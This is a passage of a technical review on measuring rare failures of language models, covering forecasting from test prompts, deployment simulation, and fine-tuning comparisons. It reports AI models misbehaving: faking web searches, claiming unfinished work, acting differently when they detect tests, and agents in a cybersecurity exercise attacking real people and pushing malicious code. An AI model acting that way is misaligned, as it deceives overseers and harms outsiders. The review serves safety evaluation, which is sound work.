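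A model can express the same fact in many ways, so the probability of one sentence is usually far lower than the probability of a harmful answer. The keyword's probability is too high, because it is calculated as if the model had already begun to comply. Either measure could still be useful for comparing forecasting methods, but neither gives the failure rate users would experience.

The researchers therefore ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku with sampled responses. They drew at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and counted a response as a failure if it contained the keyword anywhere. The method's forecasts of the worst prompt's failure probability were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Using the failure probability of the worst prompt in the test set as the forecast gave an average error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, a factor of about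 three. The method also correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which the worst prompt's failure probability would pass 50%.

These errors are much smaller than those in the main experiment, but the task was also easier. With 100 responses per prompt, the researchers could not observe a nonzero failure probability below 1%, so the forecasts covered a much narrower range. The larger set had at most 10,000 prompts. A response that mentions the keyword may also be harmless, so even this check used an imperfect measure of failure.

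Importance sampling could supply better inputs. Jones and colleagues suggest this themselves, and Angell and colleagues present their estimates as replacements for the stand-ins.

### Predicting the risk from new rewordings

Angell and colleagues tested such a prediction on their 7,725 Grok-3 rewordings, using the failure probabilities they had estimated by importance sampling. They randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings to a test set and the other 70% to a set representing later use.

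They wanted to predict the chance that at least one of n new prompts would have a failure probability above a threshold. Unlike Jones and colleagues, they did not fit a curve to the highest values. If F is the share of test prompts at or below the threshold, the predicted chance is

1 − F^n

For example, if 1% of the test prompts have a failure probability above 10%, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts exceeds that level is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Angell and colleagues found that these predictions closely matched the results on the larger set at different thresholds.

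This is encouraging evidence that a tester can predict risk from estimates of real failure probabilities, but the test was fairly easy. A random split puts seven or eight of a typical request's 25 rewordings in the test set and the rest in the other set, so the "unseen" prompts were new wordings of requests the researchers had already tested. Keeping all of a request's rewordings in the same set would have made the test harder.

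The larger set was also only about 2.3 times the size of the test set, while Jones and colleagues forecast for sets up to 900 times as large. Without a fitted tail, the formula cannot predict a failure probability higher than that of the worst prompt in the test. Above that value, F equals 1, so the predicted risk is zero for any number of new prompts. Using importance sampling to estimate each prompt's failure probability, together with a fitted line for the tail, might remove some of the weaknesses of each approach.

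### Kinds of prompts missing from the test

Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and their later prompts from the same source. In real use, the test set may lack a whole kind of prompt that users send. If one request in 10,000 belongs to an unusually dangerous kind, a random test set of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a million requests will include about 100. When the test set contains none, its highest scores all come from safer kinds of prompts, and extending their trend can greatly underestimate the worst failure.

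*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts labelled as toxic, measuring the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated this probability for the worst prompt in all eleven open models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

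They trace the errors to three causes. The first is chance variation in the test set, which tends to make the forecast too high when the line uses only the top ten scores. By luck, the highest-scoring of 1,000 prompts may be a one-in-10,000 prompt, and treating it as roughly one in 1,000 makes the line rise too steeply. This may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. The second is that the tail may curve rather than follow a straight line, which can cause an error in either direction. The third is that a dangerous kind of prompt may be missing from the test set, which makes the forecast too low. A better forecasting formula cannot fix this problem if the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

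Changing the mix of prompts has a similar effect. Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which users try to extract a secret password from a model. When they based the forecast on only the mildest type of attempt and applied it to the other types, the squared error rose more than fourfold.

As a remedy, they propose fine-tuning the model so that its failure probabilities on common prompts better predict those on rare ones. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by almost half, and it barely changed the model. They warn that a model trained this way may lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by failing later in the response, where the score does not detect it. They checked for this in the password game by sampling longer responses and found no leaks in the trained models. The method has been tried only on models with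 up to eight billion parameters, and it requires a large training set that includes the dangerous kinds of prompts.

People also change their prompts once they learn which ones work. A prompt that was one in a million during testing can become common within hours if someone posts it online, and then the expected number of failures depends mostly on how many people copy it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts do not cover users who adapt, and suggest updating the forecasts with new prompts while the model is in use.

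## Estimating failure rates in real use before release

The forecasts in the previous section start from prompts that testers wrote or generated, which may be quite different from what real users send. A developer that has already released a model can do better by replaying real conversations with that model and having the new one answer. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5 models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their data also show that a model's score on a set of hard prompts is a poor guide to its failures in ordinary use.

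### Scores on hard prompts and rates in use

A system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's cards report the share of unsafe responses to "Challenging Prompts", which are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, Williams and colleagues compared these scores with the rates they later measured in ChatGPT traffic.

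| Category | Unsafe responses to Challenging Prompts | Unsafe responses in real use, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The scores are far higher than the rates in real use because OpenAI chose prompts that had caused trouble. The violence score is about 1,200 times the real rate and the sexual content score about 60 times, so no single factor converts scores into real rates. Violence appears two and a half times as common as sexual content in the test but is one-eighth as common in use.

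The two scores of 0.0% are the easiest to misread. Showing that a rate is below 4.6 in 100,000 takes about 65,000 responses without a failure, even if they come from the right kind of prompts. The comparison gives the scores as percentages without the number of prompts or a bound on the rate. Kaur found that such omissions are common in other developers' documents. Reflection's report on its Beam model also gives the results of repeated attempts, but they describe a determined attacker rather than ordinary traffic.

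Hard prompts also cover only the failures that someone thought to test. GPT-5.1 introduced a failure that nobody was tracking, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Prompts about violence and hate would not have revealed this behavior.

Estimates can also be wrong because models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of the model's work came from real use or a test. The copy labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of standard tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 also discussed how its work would be overseen or graded in 62% and 76% of transcripts from two groups of tests for misaligned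 behaviour, and in 0.12% of transcripts from real use.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate can be badly wrong. Suppose a model recognises the test in 90% of runs and never fails in them, but fails in 10% of the remaining runs. The measured failure rate will be 1%, a tenth of the rate in real use. Drawing more samples would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

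### Replaying past conversations

The method of Williams and colleagues, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. **Sample conversations.** Pick user messages at random from recent traffic with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. **Regenerate the next response.** Let the new model answer the message in an environment as close to the real product as possible.
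3. **Audit the responses.** Use an automated search to look for kinds of failure that nobody has defined yet.
4. **Grade them.** Write a fixed grading instruction for each kind of failure, including any new ones, and count how often each occurs. That share is the forecast.
5. **Check the forecast.** If the model is released, apply the same graders to its real traffic and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. It tracked 20 categories, of which eleven were disallowed or harmful content and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work the model had not done. GPT-5 Thinking graded every response.

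Each forecast is a per-response failure rate for a mix of prompts taken from actual use, so researchers don't have to weight the prompts or guess what users will ask. However, the study left out business accounts, API access, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data. If people save their riskiest requests for temporary chats, the real rate across the whole product is higher than both the forecast and the figure that Williams and colleagues checked it against.

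Grader errors matter less for checking a forecast than for measuring the true rate, because the same graders are used for both the predicted and the observed rates. However, five of the 20 rates in GPT-5.4's traffic were below 10 in 100,000, and at rates that low, most flags could be false alarms.

### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer may first want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. For nine categories, changes in the Challenging Prompts score can also be used to predict this. Across three releases, the real failure rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts score did so in seven (54%).

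The gap is partly due to one category, extremism. The Challenging Prompts gave every model an extremism score of 0.0%, so they predicted no change each time, which accounts for three of their six misses. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the Challenging Prompts in seven. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less, the simulation was right eight times and the Challenging Prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

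The forecast rates look very accurate at first. Across 60 category-release pairs, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

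But some failures are a hundred times as common as others, and these differences tend to persist from one model to the next. Any forecast that preserves this order will correlate highly with the actual rates. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would not change. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

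In a planned test of this comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were true. The simulation scored better than the no-change assumption in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the test did not support the claim that the simulation was more accurate (p = 0.66).

They point out that the simulation had a smaller error than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. But this subset is chosen with hindsight, and an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on rates that changed. Before release, a developer can see only which rates are forecast to change. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least a factor of 1.5. Five of these got the direction right, but the other three, for harassment, fabricated facts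 and calculator hacking, predicted a fall when the rate rose.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 in 100,000 but occurred at 35.2 in 100,000, about 21 times the forecast. Four other forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were underestimates. A developer deciding on a release should probably be more suspicious of a low forecast than a high one.

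The GPT-5.4 results above also come from forecasts registered after the model's release. The team registered a first set on March 6, improved the simulation after the model came out, and registered the second set, used here, on April 20, before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected the figures used for comparison, and the results above include those corrections. The simulation's advantage over the Challenging Prompts was not statistically significant in the original forecasts (p = 0.13), clear in the revised ones (p = 0.006), and borderline after the corrections (p = 0.047).

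### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users send the new model different messages or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Any gap between the simulated and real rates must then come from the simulation or from chance.

This gap explained most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without the gap, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that a difference in the software that generated the responses mainly caused the gap, and they have since corrected that difference. Only another release can show whether the correction works.

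Changes in what users send had a smaller effect here, perhaps because the four models were similar and were released within seven months of each other. A model with new tools could attract requests that no earlier conversation contains. The method also regenerates only one response, so it misses failures that build up as the user and the new model respond to each other. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

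The rate in use also changes over time. For a typical category, the weekly rate varied more during a single model's time in use than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's updates, including changes to the system prompt. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, but now think that using only the most recent traffic would be more accurate.

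Replaying conversations largely solved the problem of models detecting that they were being tested. The copy of GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, and almost the same share of real ones.

### Rare failures and outside testers

OpenAI says the method, as tested, can't be expected to measure failures that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million messages a day would produce about 500 failures in that time.

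Finding a new kind of failure takes more examples than counting a known one. For their audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues assumed they would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times. On that assumption, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, the audit could reliably detect those with a rate above about 1 in 35,000, and it found none. The assumption is hard to check because calculator hacking is the only new failure known from these releases. The researchers found that an audit of simulated traffic would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but that failure was fairly common. For rarer failures, they suggest a form of importance sampling.

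Outside testers don't have OpenAI's records, so the team tested a public substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share their chats. Estimates based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher failure rate 64% of the time. Outside testers also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

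Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real rates. Estimation errors were about 37 times larger in six categories connected with tools and long tasks, such as misreporting what a tool returned. Most WildChat conversations are short, and about 3% of those sampled contained only a greeting. Old public chats can therefore roughly predict how often a chatbot will fail, but they predict agents' failures poorly.

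### Agents and whole runs

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, sometimes hundreds, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each step may look harmless even when the whole sequence is harmful, so the natural unit for a failure rate is a whole run, from the instruction to the end of the task.

Replaying runs that use tools is harder than replaying chats because the new model's actions would affect real systems. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools' outputs, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model, used to tell real sessions from simulated ones, initially mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past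 tool outputs and read-only network services. When they replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the failure rates roughly matched the real ones. This shows that the simulation was realistic for that model, but not that it can predict a new model's failure rates.

Most tests of agents use invented tasks and far fewer runs. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but a human reviewer stopped it. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

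Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, but that average describes none of the models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 13% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 6.6% |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count of nine for Mythos 5. The five other models averaged about nine runs each. A model with no failures in nine runs could still have a failure rate of up to 28%, which is higher than the share observed for Mythos 5. The incident therefore doesn't show that the other five models were safer.

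The bounds also assume independent runs, but these runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. One failure therefore made others more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the exercise had no solution within its limits. UK AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The 21% figure from those 43 runs is therefore a poor estimate for any other setting, and UK AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

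A very large denominator can be as misleading as a small one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes searches for cases where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the model might have had internet access, and found three cases, or one per 47,000 transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found those three and one more, or one per 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work, where such an incident was unlikely or impossible. A failure rate for agents should count only runs in which the failure could have happened.

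### Replaying the incident

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports two sets of follow-up experiments at UK AISI, both in simulations with no connection to real systems.

In the first set, they restarted the most serious run just before the attack, using the summary the agent would have relied on to continue its work. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as low as 89% in the first case and as high as 28% in the second. Both rates apply only to runs that have already reached that point, so they don't measure how often a fresh run would reach it.

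Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked directly, they said it would harm real people. A test that asks a model what would be wrong can therefore give a very different result from one that lets it act.

The second set measured how widespread the behaviour was across 100 invented cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise started after several failed attempts and was run two to five times per model. The table shows how often a run reached the final stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

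| Model | Runs | Reached the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Mythos 5 reached the final stage in 60% of these runs, although it took unsanctioned actions of any kind in only 21% of the original runs. The new exercises began after the permitted routes had failed, which probably made misconduct more likely. They are useful for comparing models under pressure, but the 60%, like a score on Challenging Prompts, is not a failure rate in ordinary use.

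The runs are also grouped, since each exercise appears several times. If Opus 5.5's 300 runs were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1%. For exercises beyond these 100, the bound is about 3%, and it holds only if the 100 are a representative sample of those exercises.

The two 0% scores may have different causes. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might go further where an attack is easier. Opus 5.5's reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, but it also often included a suspicion that the exercise was a test of its conduct. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs hit a text length limit before they were due to end.

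The trend between models is hard to interpret because models may suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer models' lower rates come from better alignment or from better recognition of tests. UK AISI gives a similar warning about its tests of whether models sabotage safety research, and adds that the tests cover a limited number of scenarios.

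A model may instead behave worse than it would in reality if it treats its surroundings as fake but not as a test of its conduct. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's output correctly described the replies from its tools as fabricated. Its 32% rate might therefore overstate how often it would do the same on a real network. The results still can't be set aside, because models also mistake real surroundings for fake ones. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described the real people it targeted as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, which reports that reasoning about being in a simulation appeared in 0.76% of internal traffic, where the work was genuine. They recommend counting misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's output describes everything around it as unreal.

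## Testing whether more fine-tuning lowered the failure rate

A developer who finds too many failures will usually fine-tune the model further and test it again. The measured failure rate can fall even if the extra training did nothing, for instance if the second test used easier prompts, a lower temperature or a more lenient judge. A fair comparison uses the same prompts, temperature and judge for both versions and draws new responses from each.

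### Prompts and pairing

Retesting only the prompts that failed last time exaggerates the improvement. Suppose a model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt answers 10,000 prompts once each and fails on about 100. If the developer sends those 100 prompts to the same model again, it will fail on only about one, which looks like a 99% improvement. Drawing new responses from both the old and the fine-tuned model corrects this, because the old model will then also fail only about once.

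Prompts used in training are also a poor test, since the model may have learned to handle only those prompts. For example, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the accuracy of the safety classifier Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8% on novel prompts. If the developer trained on one wording of a request, the test set should also exclude other wordings of that request.

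Sending both versions the same prompts allows a paired analysis. For each prompt, the tester subtracts the new failure rate from the old one, then calculates the standard error from these differences. Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference when both models tend to fail on the same prompts, which is likely for two versions of one model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more than two versions.

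When each prompt has a single yes-or-no result, such as whether any of its 50 responses failed, the usual paired test is McNemar's. It ignores prompts with the same result both times. If b prompts failed only before the training and c failed only after it, the test statistic, as given in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, but the formula is unreliable when few prompts change outcome. Suppose five of the eight failing prompts in the running example stop failing and no others start. The statistic is 5, but if each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time. The tester should instead use the exact probability or a correction such as Yates', which *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026) applied to medical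 questions. Yates' correction lowers the statistic in this example to 3.2.

### How many responses the comparison needs

Suppose the developer hopes to halve the failure rate in the running example, from 0.4% to 0.2%. If every response is to a different prompt, the number needed from each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The answer is about 11,700 responses per version. Detecting a fall from 0.04% to 0.02% would take about 118,000.

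Drawing several responses per prompt raises the total, because failures cluster on certain prompts. Miller gives a formula for a paired test with k responses per prompt:

prompts needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [V + (noise before + noise after) / k] / (p₁ − p₂)²

V is the variance across prompts of the change in failure probability, and each noise term is that version's average p(1 − p). The table applies this to the running example. In the second row, where the versions get different prompts, V is instead the sum of the two versions' between-prompt variances.

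| Design | Prompts per version | Responses per prompt | Responses per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every response to a different prompt | 11,700 | 1 | 11,700 |
| Different prompts for each version, every failure probability halves | 980 | 50 | 49,000 |
| Same prompts, every failure probability halves | 370 | 50 | 18,500 |
| Same prompts, half of the failing prompts stop failing | 530 | 50 | 26,500 |

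A test on the original 200 prompts would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting the change in the third row. These figures are rough because so few prompts fail. The software library *evalci* (2026) can instead estimate power by simulation, accounting for prompts that are hard for both models.

A test can be underpowered if its planned sample size ignores clustering. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) calculated how many pairs of results it needed, then ran each coding task 13 times. Clustering made the variance 2.4 to 12.4 times what it would have been with independent results, so the planned power no longer applied. The conclusions depended on just 36 tasks.

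### Usefulness and needless refusals

A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on any safety benchmark (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025). The developer therefore also needs to test both versions on ordinary tasks and on harmless prompts, including some that sound dangerous. In *SafeDecoding* (2024), a model fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests tended to refuse harmless ones too.

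Even a small rise in needless refusals can affect many users. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and the training halves the failure rate on those from 0.4% to 0.2%. That prevents 20 failures per million requests. If the rate of needless refusals on the harmless requests rises by one percentage point, that adds 9,900 refusals per million requests. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% with 80% power takes about 3,800 independent responses per version.

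A broken model can also score as safe without refusing. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained to forget hazardous biology. It answered 26% of four-option questions correctly, about chance, and the score stayed the same however many answers they sampled. When they asked for written answers, the judge found no leaks because the model produced gibberish.

### Training on failures the model rarely produces

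Ordinary reinforcement learning becomes less effective as failures get rarer, because it directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model generates one. A failure with a one-in-a-million probability has a 67% chance of never appearing in 400,000 training samples. Its probability may still fall if training suppresses similar responses.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, introduced a method called RePULSe that trains a second language model to find these failures. The second model's target is to generate each response in proportion to

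main model's probability × exp(−b × reward)

which favours responses that score badly but that the main model might still give. The number b sets how strongly it favours low scores. Training repeats four steps:

1. The second model generates several responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Each response gets a weight, as in importance sampling. The weight is the quantity above divided by the second model's own probability for the response, rescaled so that the weights for each prompt add up to one.
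3. An update to the second model brings its output distribution closer to the target.
4. The main model generates its own responses. One part of its update raises the average reward in the ordinary way, and another lowers the probability of the responses from step 1, according to their weights.

The second model could easily end up producing only one kind of failure, so Zhao and colleagues trained it with an objective that penalises gaps in coverage. They also tried applying ordinary reinforcement learning to the bad responses in step 4, but this raised the probability of the least bad ones, and the main model learned to produce them.

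In a toy experiment, the small model DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, few enough to calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Under standard reinforcement learning, this probability fell quickly and then levelled off, while under RePULSe it kept falling to a much lower level. Average reward was almost the same for all methods, but by the end the RePULSe model was producing phrases such as "member member". The reward measured only toxicity, so producing nonsense did not lower it.

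Two larger experiments used 20,000 training prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary, and added a penalty for drifting from the original model.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum response length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Score that counted as bad | below −5 | below −7 |
| Test per trained copy | 10,000 new prompts, 5 responses each | 2,500 new prompts, 4 responses each |
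| Copies trained per setting | 10 | 5 |

Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with two standard methods, PPO and REINFORCE, and with a version of REINFORCE that penalized low scores more harshly. They also tested a version of RePULSe that used only the main model to find failures. RePULSe requires about twice as much sampling per update, so they gave it half as many updates.

In both experiments, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between bad responses and average performance, measured as reward minus the drift penalty. In the first experiment, this advantage appeared only among the settings where bad responses were rarest. RePULSe also seemed to resist an automated prompt search better, but that test covered only ten harmful requests.

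The optimum under a drift penalty still includes some bad responses, so Zhao and colleagues point out that a model that gives fewer must have a lower penalised score. But this unavoidable loss can be very small. In the earlier example where 1 in 31 responses was unsafe at the optimum, removing only those responses would lower the penalised score by about 0.003, compared with a reward gap of 0.2. A larger loss probably means that training has not reached the optimum or has also disturbed good responses.

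The main weakness of these experiments is that they used the same reward model for training and for judging which test responses were bad. Some of the improvement may therefore come from exploiting that model's errors, and a separate judge would give stronger evidence. The tests were also too small to measure the one-in-a-million failures that motivated the method. In the second experiment, a copy with no bad responses in 10,000 could still have had a failure rate of 0.03%.

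When the drift penalty was low and training was further from finished, RePULSe did worse than standard methods given twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues also expect it to be harder to use on models that already fail rarely, because the second model then has little to learn from. They warn that the second model would be dangerous if someone stole or released a capable version.

Reisizadeh and colleagues used a simpler form of this idea to make models forget facts. Their method, RULE, repeatedly samples answers from the current model and adds any that reveal those facts to the list of things to forget. After training to forget facts about fictional authors, the model leaked at least once in 128 tries on 4.1% of questions, compared with 83.5% for similar training without this step. The improvement was much smaller on news articles. Because RULE samples from the model itself, it will also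 tend to run out of examples as leaks become rare.

### Narrowing the output distribution

Scholten and colleagues took a different approach, training the model to give less varied responses to sensitive prompts. They measured variety by the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

entropy = −sum over tokens of (probability × log probability)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. They averaged entropy over the tokens of each response and added the average as a penalty to an existing method for making models forget. On the small model Phi-1.5, a stronger penalty reduced the spread of leak scores to nearly zero on the prompts to be forgotten. They also set the temperature to 0 whenever the model's average confidence in its top token passed a threshold.

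The penalty can also make responses to unrelated prompts less varied. Scholten and colleagues restored the variety by rewarding entropy on prompts about facts the model should keep. The effect on the model's general usefulness was minor.

Low entropy alone doesn't make a model safe. If a harmful opening has a probability of 0.6, the quickest way to lower the entropy is to raise that probability towards 1. The method therefore depends on the rest of the training to make a safe response the most likely one.

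A later test by Reisizadeh and colleagues found no benefit from the penalty. On Llama-3.2-1B, 24.6% of single answers leaked with the penalty and 20.6% without it. The model leaked at least once in 128 tries on 76.4% of questions with the penalty and 74.5% without it. These figures overstate real leaks, since a model that had never seen the facts was counted as leaking at rates of 16.9% and 62.2%, presumably because of lucky guesses or judging errors. The result casts doubt on the method but doesn't rule it out, because it may depend on the model and the strength of the penalty.

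### Refusals that hide rising compliance

Testing with greedy decoding can miss that a fix has failed. In 2026, *The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding* described this problem in Booster, a defence meant to keep a model safe after fine-tuning on harmful data. After that fine-tuning, the defended model still looked safe under greedy decoding but gave harmful responses when sampled. Probability had moved from refusal tokens to compliant ones without changing which token was most likely. For example, the greedy response would stay the same if the probability of a refusal opening fell from 0.99 to 0.6. The paper's remedy penalises this shift during later fine-tuning and consistently reduced harmful responses under sampling.

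A tester with access to the weights can check for this shift by comparing the total probability of refusal openings before and after training. The total has to include different wordings of a refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that, for prompts that models refused under greedy decoding, 43% of samples at temperature 2 departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those were still refusals, worded differently.

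Some defences seem to remain effective under repeated sampling. *ShallowDefend* (2026) tested models trained to state a decision, such as refusing or complying, before answering. Across 12 samples per harmful request at various decoding settings, the trained models almost never decided to comply. But 12 clean responses to a prompt are still consistent with a failure probability of up to 22% for that prompt. The untrained models also complied with few requests, so there was little room for improvement.

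### Variation between training runs

Fine-tuning is partly random, for example in the order of the training examples. Fraser and colleagues measured the effect of this randomness by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on harmless question-and-answer data, which is known to weaken safety training. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data, for 150 copies in all. They tested the copies on 440 unsafe requests.

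In the most extreme case, copies of Llama trained on the same data with the same settings fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. With one response to each of 440 requests, sampling alone typically changes a score by at most about two points, so much of this difference probably came from training. Scores also varied between seeds at temperature 0.

The number of copies a developer needs to test depends on the claim. Two models are enough to show that a particular model is safer than its predecessor. But to show that a training method lowers failure rates, the developer needs several copies trained with the method and several trained without it, because more responses from one copy don't show how much other copies would differ. If copies usually varied as much as in the extreme case, the failure rates of two methods with one copy each would have to differ by about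 11 percentage points to be convincing. With five copies each, a difference of about six points would be enough.

A developer who trains several copies may also be tempted to report the best one. Its score is probably partly luck, so the developer should test that copy again with new responses before releasing it.

### A lower average with the same worst prompts

Suppose extra training in the running example completely fixes six of the eight failing prompts and leaves the other two with a failure probability of 10%. The average failure rate falls from 0.4% to 0.1%, but the highest failure probability for any prompt is still 10%.

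Comparing results prompt by prompt shows this. A prompt that still fails 10% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of producing 50 clean responses in a row, so that result is good evidence of improvement. Partial improvements are harder to confirm, since detecting a fall from 10% to 5% on one prompt takes about 430 responses from each version. The tester can collect that many for a few prompts by using the first test to pick out the worst ones, then drawing new responses to them from both versions.

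Zhao and colleagues also reported the average score of the worst responses (the bottom 0.01% in one experiment and 0.3% in the other), and RePULSe did better on this measure too. However, they combined responses from all prompts and drew only four or five per prompt. A prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of producing no failures in five responses, so we can't tell from these results whether the worst prompts improved.

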